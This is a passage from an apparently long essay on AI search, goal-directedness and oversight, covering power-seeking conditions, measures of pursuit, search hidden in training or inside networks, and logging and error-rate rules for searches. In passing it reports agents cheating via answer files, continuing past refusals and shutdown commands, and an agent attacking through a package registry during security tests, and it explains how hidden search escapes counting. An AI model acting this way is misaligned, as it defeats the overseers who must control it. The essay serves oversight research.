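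The author accepts that many highly optimized things are harmless, such as a dumpling that weighs exactly one kilogram, but a baseball optimized for speed without limit would be catastrophic. The author thinks the danger depends on whether the answer is optimal within a broad enough domain, which is close to what search breadth is meant to measure.

The least supported step in this thought experiment is the jump from a clumsy program to a self-improving one. Its simple loop, which queries a model and runs what comes back, now looks ordinary, because developers deliberately build the same kind of loop around coding agents. It therefore takes very little code to turn a model that answers questions into one that acts.

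### Whether agency and optimization are independent

One reader summarized the post as claiming that agency is "orthogonal to optimization power", so that a system could have a lot of either without the other. The author called this a reasonable takeaway. A critic in the comments called it clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. The critic mainly argued that a system has to think while carrying out a plan as well as while drawing it up, so it is misleading to imagine that the system first optimizes every step and that agency comes in only when it executes them.

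The author replied that the story contains no such finished plan. The model produces one step at a time, on request, based on what has happened so far. Thinking of a good next step takes optimization power, whereas agency means carrying out the step or wanting somebody to carry it out. The critic admitted not having read the post very carefully but thought the objection still applied.

Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes choosing among options (selection) from steering along a single path (control), and warns that almost any discussion of agency and optimization will be confused without this distinction. The post's author is thinking mainly of selection, where a system produces an output and someone else decides whether to use it. In that case, a strong model can answer a hazardous question without pursuing anything itself, because its user supplies all the pursuit.

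The critic is thinking of control, where how an agent pursues a goal is much harder to separate from how capable it is. A research agent that gives up at the first dead link or refused login will achieve little, however good its ideas are, so persistence is part of what makes an agent effective. Even so, the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained on cheating suggests that training can change how an agent pursues a goal without making it much more capable.

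### Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power

Pursuit worries researchers most when it leads a system to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence. In the second essay of a series on solving the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people often move too quickly from "power would be useful to this system" to "this system will try to get it", and says his own earlier work left the idea too vague. He sets out what else would have to be true for a system to seek power.

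Some of the conditions concern agency. The system must be able to plan, and its plans must drive its behaviour. A language model that writes a decent business plan on request meets the first requirement but perhaps not the second, since it may not choose its words by predicting their consequences. The system's search must also include plans for gaining power in ways nobody intended, which Carlsmith calls "rogue" options. Finally, the system must carry out the plan it chooses, which people often fail to do when, for example, they resolve to go to the gym every day.

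Other conditions concern motivation. The system's goals must be about what happens in the world, over a period long enough for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into extra computers, even if having them would help.

The system must also prefer its best rogue option to its best legitimate one. Carlsmith presents this comparison as a diagram, but a simplified version fits in one line. The system goes rogue if

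p × S + (1 − p) × F − C > A

Here p is the chance of success, S is how much the system values success, F is how much it values failure, C is how much it minds what it would have to do along the way, and A is the value of its best legitimate option. Suppose S is 100, F is −50, C is 10 and A is 20. The system then goes rogue only if p is above 53%.

The amount of search affects this comparison because a system can compare only the options it has considered. If the best of five rogue plans has a 40% chance of success, the system stays within the rules. If it considers 500 and finds one with a 60% chance, that plan is worth 30 and the system goes rogue, although its goals have not changed. But a longer search might also find a better legitimate plan, and one worth 35 would keep the system within the rules.

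Search breadth affects C. A system with many routes to power may find one that its inhibitions do not cover, as in Arbital's example of the AI that keeps finding new drugs. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Arbital about preventing this. He thinks few routes would remain if developers could reliably instil inhibitions against lying, manipulation, hacking and anything else they would not approve of. He also suggests that if developers could filter the plans a system considers, they might remove the rogue ones before the system compares them with anything.

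Carlsmith judged that existing agents already met several of these conditions at least weakly, since they could plan, act on their plans, follow them through and choose actions for their results. He found it harder to tell whether their search included rogue plans and whether they looked far enough ahead. The security-test incidents of 2026 are some evidence on the first question, since Mythos 5 planned and carried out an attack through a public software registry. But it was trying to retrieve a flag, a much narrower goal than the lasting power Carlsmith has in mind.

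His conditions help diagnose deliberate power-seeking but would miss many other failures. Best-of-n sampling requires no planning or foresight, so a system that uses it can meet none of the conditions and still give a user a wrong fix that passes its tests.

### Turner's objection

Arguments about pursuit often assume that a trained system contains something like an evaluator and searches for whatever plan the evaluator rates highest. In symbols,

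chosen plan = argmax E(plan)

where E is the evaluator's rating and argmax picks out the plan with the highest one. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that trained systems need not work like this. A system that did would have a winner's curse inside it, because a wide enough search would turn up plans that fool its own evaluator.

Turner's alternative is shard theory, which holds that training produces many partial tendencies, or "shards", that are active in different situations. A juice shard, for example, pushes the system toward plans that lead to drinking juice and perhaps away from plans that don't. A system made of shards can pursue juice effectively without searching every possible plan for the one that a juice evaluator would score highest.

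A discussion under *What does it mean to ask "how hard should I optimize"?* brings the two pictures closer together. One participant objected to a model of agents that included such a maximizing step. The other replied that the step was not central and that the notation was somewhat misleading. The search could use a "good enough" threshold, and could consider how likely a plan is to succeed and how well it would survive surprises. This concession also matters for risk, because a search that stops at "good enough" puts less pressure on its evaluator than one that always takes the top score.

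In *ricraz's Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that shard theory's advocates were so keen to rebut the picture of a rational maximizer that they ignored the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. One advocate agreed that the theory had a substantial gap here and was still working out how shards would plan and reflect. If shards tend to merge into something like a maximizer as systems become more capable, Turner's objection would apply mostly to weaker systems.

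The objection does not apply to best-of-n, because the program around the model does return the candidate with the highest score. It applies to claims about what happens inside a model, where the evidence is mixed. Two of Roth and colleagues' models used the answer file only when they already knew where it was, which seems more like a habit that a situation triggers than a thorough search for points. The Claude models that spent hours trying one route after another to a flag seem closer to maximizing. But persistence can also be a habit, and training that rewards only solved exercises could easily instil it.

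### Predicting behaviour from a goal

An overseer doesn't need to know what happens inside a model if outward behaviour is enough to measure pursuit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by attributing a goal to it than by guessing at random.

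Their first example is a mouse in a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The evaluator proposes a goal, "get the cheese", and builds a family of predictions from it, ranging from a mouse that always misses the cheese to one that always gets it. Each prediction assumes a certain level of success and is otherwise as random as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to. For a single choice, this gives

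probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β represents how competently the mouse pursues the goal, and is negative for a mouse that tends to avoid the cheese. The evaluator picks the β that best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour and calculates

MEG = average of [ln(probability the goal model gave the action) − ln(probability under random choice)]

summed over all the decisions. For this mouse, the best model predicts a move towards the cheese with 80% probability. The first term averages −0.50, the second is −0.69, and the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. So does any system that cannot affect the thing it is supposed to want. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 as well, because the measure reflects how unlikely it is that the result is an accident, whether the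 result is good or bad.

MacDermott and colleagues then tried the measure on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent must travel from the top left corner to the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top edge, while a wind sometimes blows it upwards. As they raised the share of moves the agent chose at random from 10% to 90%, its score on the measure fell towards zero.

In a second experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the official goal fell as the task became easier, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. They also had the algorithm search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, and the score for that goal stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest target squares, so it looked strongly directed towards them.

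A theorem about goal-directedness could help an overseer who cannot wait for long-term results. If a system can influence a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must look at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. An agent steering towards a particular result next week should therefore already show signs of steering what happens tomorrow.

MEG has serious drawbacks for setting oversight. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each, so 100 two-way choices can score up to 69 nats, while one can score at most 0.69. A long run can therefore score higher than a short one just because it contains more evidence. The assistant that makes single payments would also score high, because MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, not how hard a system will push to reach it. If the assistant always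 picks the right account out of a million, and the evaluator counts the user's instruction as part of the goal, it scores 13.8 nats for one decision, even though it might give up as soon as a payment failed.

The measure also has practical limits. The evaluator must run different policies in the same environment, which is easy in a grid world but very difficult for a research agent on the internet. MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation may be intractable for large problems. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if one early choice sends them to different parts of the environment.

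### Using all of one's ability

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to isolate the second cause. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and measure it as

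GD = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly in absolute terms, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

The researchers tested this with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height, so a careful model would measure several times and average the results. To estimate the model's full ability, the researchers had it measure blocks as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task.

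Two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough that it should average 17.4 cm (an invented figure), which is 2.4 cm above the random average. If its towers average only 16.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm, so its score is 1.2 ÷ 2.4, or 0.5.

A second task gave the model the heights and asked for two towers as nearly equal as possible, which requires thinking of many arrangements and comparing them. A third also had the model build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined everything. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times for each task and number of blocks.

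No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the tower task with measurements or on the combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took only one per block and built a poor pair of towers. Longer transcripts did not explain the drop in measurements. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so they got lower scores.

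The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a real property of a model. The ranking also roughly matched results from a separate test of persistence, except for the Gemini models. In that test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. In a test of instructions with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a prompt to "really go for it" improved performance and a prompt saying that the answer didn't matter worsened it, but even with encouragement the model fell well short of using its full ability.

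These models are old, and the researchers could not properly test reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. More fundamentally, most customers want a model with a high score. A model that measures each block only once is careless, which does not make it safer. Everitt and colleagues do point out that many ethical principles require partial goal-directedness, since making money is fine but making it by fraud is not. However, their formula does not distinguish between ethical restraint and laziness.

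It would also be a poor way to detect cheating. A model that found the true block heights in a file could average about 17.5 cm with five blocks, and in the example above it would score 1.04. Everitt and colleagues interpret any score above 1 as a sign that the evaluator misjudged the model's abilities, so the behaviour an overseer most needs to notice would look like a small measurement error.

### Choices the evaluator makes

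*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that measures of this kind depend on choices the observer makes. This is true of both formulas. For example, a mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 on MEG if the evaluator asks about cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time. The same behaviour scores the maximum of 0.69 if the evaluator asks about the mouse's position.

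If a system's own actions could count as its goal, every predictable system would be perfectly goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by measuring goals only over outcomes in the environment. They accept that the choice of outcomes is then crucial. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little, and an evaluator who overlooks the outcome a system is pursuing may get a misleadingly low score. They therefore describe their measure, MEG, as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of such evidence does not show that a system has no goals.

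Everitt and colleagues' measure depends on how the evaluator divides a task into parts. Several models fully used their abilities when balancing two towers but not on other tasks, so a different selection of tasks would have given a different impression. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small job than on a large one, and it measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that neglects its measurements because it learned in training to finish quickly may be pursuing the goal of speed very well.

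A measure can be useful even if it depends on an observer's choices. Exam results depend on what the examiner asks, and optimization power depends on a ranking and a baseline. But this dependence is a problem for regulation, because the developer usually knows the system best and would have an interest in choosing the variables and tasks that make it look least driven.

### What an overseer could measure instead

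A single number for goal-directedness is therefore too unreliable to determine how strictly an agent is overseen. A narrower test that records how the agent responds to particular obstacles looks more practical. The evaluator should separate accidents from obstacles that express somebody's decision. People generally want an agent to work around accidents, such as a missing file or a collapsed tower. But the agent should respect a denied permission, a notice that a system is off limits or a command to shut down, because somebody chose to impose it.

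Suppose two agents each work around 90% of accidents, but one continues past 1% of refusals and the other past 40%. They could get almost the same overall persistence score, even though the second needs far stricter oversight. To test for resistance to shutdown, an evaluator can issue a stop command partway through a task and count how often the agent takes any further step towards its goal. Anthropic's reruns with prohibitions were broadly similar tests, and the results differed greatly between forms of refusal.

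A bad result on such a test is a good reason to tighten oversight, but a good result is only a weak reason to relax it. An agent that respects every refusal in 150 runs could still have a true rate of ignoring them of about 2%. It may also behave differently when it believes the scenario is real.

The anagram persistence test, which Everitt and colleagues mention as a measure of human motivation, could also be adapted for AI agents. In this test, people try to form words from sets of letters, some of which make no word, and a psychologist records how long they keep trying. An evaluator could give an agent an impossible task with a working way to give up, then count its distinct attempts before it does so. The count would exclude repeated attempts because Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes repeat an action only because they are stuck in a loop. It would measure both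 the agent's pursuit of the task and how much it searches when nobody limits it.

Pursuit cannot replace search amount as a measure, though. Best-of-n has no persistence, but a larger n can make it far more likely that a wrong fix reaches the user. Pursuit is also a poor measure of how much an agent can affect, since a chess engine pursues victory relentlessly but can only move pieces. Measuring pursuit is most useful for agents that decide when to stop and whether to work around a refusal. For those agents, a cap on attempts limits how long the pursuit lasts, and testing how they respond to refusals gives some idea of what they will do before they reach the cap.

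## Search that an overseer cannot count

A cap on attempts limits only the search a system does while in use, but much of the search can happen earlier, during training. A network can learn to output immediately the answer that a search would have found. Its users then benefit from that search without running it, and an overseer who counts attempts will see hardly any.

### Chess with and without search

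Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero shows how a network can learn the results of a search. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the game's result. A tree search then improves on this first guess by simulating hundreds or millions of continuations. It favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network rates as likely, and that have led to good positions so far. The more often the search returns to a move, the more likely AlphaZero is to play it. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those the search produced, so the next search starts from a better guess.

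Even with search running, the number of positions examined was a poor guide to strength. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then a champion chess program, with one minute per move. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games, though it examined 80,000 positions a second, or about 4.8 million per move, while Stockfish examined 70 million a second.

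In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues built a chess program that plays without tree search. They had a later version of Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. The 15.3 billion estimates took 50 milliseconds each, or about 24 years of computing if run one after another. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. During a game, the network rates every legal move and the program plays the highest-rated one. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes a different chess network, calls this distilling a search-based algorithm into a model.

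| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament rating (Elo) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, using only its move probabilities | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, using only its estimates of the result | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

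AlphaZero with search is rated 171 points above the searchless network, so it should take about 73% of the points in a match between them. Without its search, AlphaZero is 478 to 693 points weaker. The two systems differ in more than search, because the searchless network has about ten times as many parameters as AlphaZero's and learned from Stockfish instead of from its own games. AlphaZero's search of 400 simulations is also tiny compared with the one in the 2017 match.

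In fast games on the website Lichess, the searchless network reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. In these games, the program consulted Stockfish whenever the network's five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, because the network otherwise tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game.

Calling the chess program "searchless" is a slight exaggeration, because it rates about 30 legal moves and plays the best, which is a small active search, one move deep. Training replaced the much larger search through later moves. An overseer counting candidates would see the number fall from millions to about 30, while the program still beat nearly every human. This substitution is harmless in a chess engine, but it can also happen in systems that do more than play chess.

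### Direct and amortized optimization

Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* names two ways of finding an answer. Direct optimization works out a solution to each new problem when it arises, as tree search does. Amortized optimization learns from many solved problems how to solve them, then applies that to new ones. It is called amortized because a large initial computation is spread over many later uses. According to the *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization*, amortized methods can be many orders of magnitude faster when the problems are similar. Many systems combine the two, as AlphaZero does when it uses its network to prioritize which moves to search.

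Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search extra training can replace. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Saved versions of the networks then played on a 9-by-9 board, searching between 1 and 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training compute, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single position. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training would cut the search needed by a factor of 225, so a program that had needed 512 positions per move would need two or three.

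The developer does the extra training once, but it saves compute on every move. Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less compute than gaining it through training, because a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare for all of them.

The rate comes from one small game, and there is probably no single rate for language models. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger inference budgets helped far more on some tests than on others, so the amount of search that training would have to replace varies greatly with the task. The nearest figure for language models is Ruiloba Portilla's estimate that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 73-fold a year, but that presumably reflects cheaper hardware as well as better training.

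### Search inside the network

Training can also produce a network that does its own search. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The training process is an optimizer because it searches through possible networks. They call a network it produces a mesa-optimizer if that network is also an optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below").

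The main worry in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is that a network's internal objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which from its behavior until it enters a maze with blue doors.

A simple model suggests when training will favour internal search. Suppose a system faces N kinds of situation, each of which calls for different behaviour, and training supplies P bits of optimization in total. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of its own optimization in each situation uses up f(x) of the training bits, and the rest have to be shared among the N situations. Each situation then gets

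(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

If each bit of internal optimization takes 50 bits of training, for example, internal search is worthwhile only when the system faces more than 50 kinds of situation. The model is crude, but it implies that general-purpose systems are more likely to search internally than narrow ones.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect that penalizing a network for running time would discourage internal search, because training would prepare more of the answers in advance. An oversight rule that became stricter with inference compute might similarly give developers a reason to move search into training, where the rule would not count it. A legal threshold on training compute might still count it.

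Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how it works inside, so researchers have to examine the network itself rather than infer the answer from a high chess rating.

### Look-ahead in chess networks

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero. They switched off its tree search and examined only the network that proposes moves. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version does not. In one, the player gives up a knight, the opponent's pawn captures it, and the player's rook moves to a new square and gives checkmate.

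The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. If the network reacted only to the current position, the square where the rook will eventually land should have no special importance. But replacing the numbers for the equivalent square in each puzzle reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares would have lowered it only to about 37%. A simple classifier that read the network's internal numbers could also predict the move after the player's next one with 92% accuracy.

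A search must compare alternatives as well as look ahead along the best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence of comparison. In its study of alternative lines of play, which used 609 puzzles, interfering with the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found faint traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traced the computation in a later Leela network and found that the network handles different candidate moves largely in parallel.

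A network of this kind does the same amount of computation for every position, whether it is comparing several lines or recognizing a familiar pattern. An overseer therefore cannot tell how much it searches by measuring its compute.

Even an overseer who could detect internal search would not know what the network would do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. In nearly half, the winning line ended in checkmate. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the late layers shifted the output toward safer-looking moves. When the researchers steered the network against this shift, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

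### Plans in Sokoban and in language models

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planner. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the agent's internal state, where it would later push each box. The predicted routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the agent replaced some that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could also steer the agent's behaviour by editing this internal plan.

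Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, predicted a similar agent's box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They distinguish having a plan from searching, which requires comparing the value of several plans. They found no sign of such a comparison and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent was not searching in this sense.

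*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, makes the distinction less clear. It reports that when a planned route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the route and erases the last few steps, which lets another route grow. Where routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The agent therefore generates, tests and selects routes in one continuous process, without producing separate candidates to count.

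The agent also sometimes walked in circles before a push it could not undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times, so the apparently wasted steps gave it time to plan. An overseer reading a log of its moves would have seen only aimless wandering.

Language models are larger and do many more kinds of task, so results from two games do not transfer to them directly. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, represented possible rhymes internally before it started the second line. When they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a line that ended in a different one. The model was planning only a few words ahead, which is much simpler than planning to break into a server.

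A language model can also plan over longer stretches by writing its reasoning down and reading it back. Bush and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, learned to correct itself in its written reasoning. An overseer can read that text, but it may not include everything the model considered.

### Why token counts mislead

Tokens are the easiest thing to count in a language model, and developers already bill for them. But two runs that use the same number of tokens can do very different amounts of useful search.

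One reason is that models improve, so a token cap that limited an older model to harmless results might not limit its successor. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes an effort setting that controls how much the model plans and checks its work. In the company's tests, Fable 5 at lower effort often matched or exceeded earlier models at their highest effort. Anthropic sells the model and gives no figures, but the claim fits what Jones found in Hex.

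The computation needed to generate a token depends on the size of the model. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 32 billion parameters does over four times as much computation per token as one with 7 billion.

A second reason is that the same number of attempts can cover a wider or narrower range of approaches. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, September 2026) tested a model on 1,000 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Another 128 attempts per problem solved 19.0% of them. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to suggest up to ten ideas for each problem, such as a theorem to try. When they divided the 128 attempts among these ideas, the original model solved 39.2% of the problems, although the suggestions added less than 0.3% to the inference compute.

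Most of the improvement came from the content of the ideas. When the researchers gave each problem the ideas meant for another, the success rate was only 23.9%. In a separate comparison, still with 128 attempts in total, going from one idea to ten also raised the success rate, from 22.7% to 39.8%, while the success rate of a single attempt hardly changed. A count of attempts would not have shown this change, because the search became broader without using more attempts.

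The extra computation had moved into training. Training the small model required generating and grading 1,024 answers for each problem in every training step, but it had to be done only once. Without further training, the small model also helped a larger model from a different family, raising its success rate on the same problems from 26.2% to 34.3%. A customer could therefore use such a helper with a model they cannot retrain, and the company running that model would see about as many attempts as before.

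As in McFadyen and colleagues' tests, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. The models are also old. Neither limitation helps an overseer much, since a coding agent already uses tests to pick out answers and newer models could use better suggestions.

### Where visible search still matters

A defender of search limits can accept all of this and reply that hidden search is limited to information the network already has. A chess network can look ahead internally because the rules never change. The research agent trying to make a product cheaper cannot work out in advance which suppliers will reply or which websites will give it access. It has to try them, and an overseer can log, count and stop each attempt. In the security-test incidents, Mythos 5 could not have learned from training alone that the package name it needed was unclaimed in a public registry.

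Conjecture's distinction supports this reply. With enough compute, a direct search can produce behaviour unlike anything the system has done before, whereas amortized behaviour tends to stay close to the training data. Evaluators can therefore learn a good deal about amortized behaviour by sampling it before release, but such sampling can't show them options that appear only when a long search interacts with a live system.

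But staying close to the training data is reassuring only if the training was sound. Gui's coding models already looked for leaked repairs as part of their amortized behaviour. Conjecture also accepts that a network trained to imitate solutions might learn to search internally, which would lead people to overestimate its safety.

Harmful plans will probably also come to require less visible search. A model that had learned more about package registries in training might need far fewer actions than Mythos 5 did to publish a malicious package, in which case a search limit chosen after the Mythos 5 incident would not stop it.

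Counting visible search is therefore most useful against harm that the attempts themselves cause, such as intrusions and floods of enquiries, and against shortcuts that an agent finds in a particular environment. It also helps with best-of-n sampling. It does little about a strong model that answers a hazardous question at once, a shortcut learned in training, or a plan that the network forms internally and carries out in one or two actions. For those, an overseer has to test what the model can do and restrict what it can access.

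## How an oversight rule based on search would work

A rule about search needs a record of how much the system searched. The easiest record to collect would be total inference compute, but *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) gives four reasons not to rely on it. Researchers know much less about how inference compute affects ability than about how training compute does. Several people can run the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other. An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends. And an agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what used to take a long search.

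A log with five separate entries would avoid some of these problems:

- Attempts: every candidate answer, plan or action, including the ones the system discards.
- Calls to the scorer: every request for a score, whoever makes it. The scorer should do the counting, because an agent can write one script that tries a million candidates, and its own log would show a single command.
- Parallel agents: all the agents working on the same task, so that an overseer can add up their attempts.
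- Running time: the time since the task began, including restarts.
- Reach: every system, account and tool that the agent could use, whether or not it did.

The log also has to show which candidate each score belongs to. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking one answer repeatedly, which makes the verdict more reliable, from generating different answers, which is search. A count of scorer calls alone would include both without separating them.

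*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) specifies a fuller log for banks that use AI agents. Each entry contains the time, the agent's identity, written reasoning, action and output, the tools it called, and what they returned. Nobody can alter past entries, and the bank's risk staff can read them without going through the team that owns the agent. Banks would typically keep the log for seven years.

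### Stronger evidence for more attempts

Geneticists already have a rule for long searches. To find DNA variants that affect a disease, they compare people with and without the disease at a huge number of places in the genome. Scientists conventionally accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. By that standard, a million tests would produce about 50,000 false discoveries if none of the variants had a real effect.

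The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the acceptable error among the tests:

threshold for each test = acceptable chance of any false result ÷ number of tests

*Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* explains that the significance threshold geneticists now widely use, 5 in 100 million, comes from dividing 0.05 by a million tests. By the same reasoning, a bad outcome is at most n times as likely in best-of-n as in a single sample.

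An overseer can apply the same division to a search. Suppose a company accepts a 1% chance that a search of 1,000 attempts delivers a bad result. If nearly every attempt is bad, as with the hard bug in the earlier examples, the checker can pass only about one bad attempt in 100,000 (0.01 ÷ 1,000). The tests in that example pass a wrong fix twice in 1,000 attempts, which is 200 times too often, so the company could allow only five attempts with those tests.

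This limits the risk from each search, but it does not guarantee that 99% of accepted results are good. Suppose only one attempt in a million at a very hard bug is correct, and the checker passes one wrong fix per 100,000 attempts. A search of 1,000 attempts then delivers a fix about 1.1% of the time, and that fix is wrong ten times out of eleven. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) make a similar point in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* about testing a single DNA variant picked at random. A single test needs no correction for multiple testing, but it would be absurd to believe a result that only just meets the 5% standard, because there was almost no reason to expect an effect.

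Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found that when a model needed more attempts to get a mathematics answer past an automatic checker, the accepted answer was more often wrong. Human experts who re-examined accepted answers judged 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two AI judges put the 49% figure at only 24% and 13%. Whoever approves a result should therefore see how many attempts came before it, and a developer should not rely on another model alone to estimate the checker's error rate.

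### Related attempts and shared blind spots

The Bonferroni correction still limits false positives when attempts resemble each other, but it is stricter than necessary. Neighbouring DNA variants tend to be inherited together, so tests on them partly repeat each other. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* counted about 7.5 million variants as 431,896 independent tests. Similarly, a thousand code fixes that differ only in their variable names would count as very few independent attempts.

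The discount is hard to estimate. Using a quick formula, Dudbridge and Gusnanto estimated that their data contained about 33,000 independent tests. They got about 228,000 with a slower method, in which they randomly labelled healthy people as patients or controls 10,000 times and recorded the strongest false result each time.

An AI developer could copy the slower method by running complete searches on tasks that have no correct answer and counting how often a search returns an answer anyway. If none of 300 such searches returned an answer, the developer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of them would in the long run. This method would also cover agents whose attempts are not independent because they learn from their failures, but it would not cover tasks that differ much from the test tasks.

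*Odds Law* (2026) shows that each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right, so adding a few checks looks like an easy way to reach one error in 100,000. In the hard-bug example, a second independent check would achieve that rate if it passed only one in 200 of the wrong fixes that got through the tests.

But suppose half of those wrong fixes contain a kind of fault that neither check can detect. Adding more similar checks then cannot reduce the error rate below one in 1,000, and a search of 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of producing at least one such fix.

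In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) calculates how misleading it can be to assume that checks are independent. In one example, half of the answers are correct, and a check catches 70% of the wrong ones on average, but some wrong answers are much harder to catch than others. If the checks were independent, about six in a million of the answers that passed ten checks would be wrong. In Han's model the figure is 18 in 1,000, roughly 3,000 times as many, because the wrong answers that pass the early checks tend to be the ones that later checks are also likely to miss.

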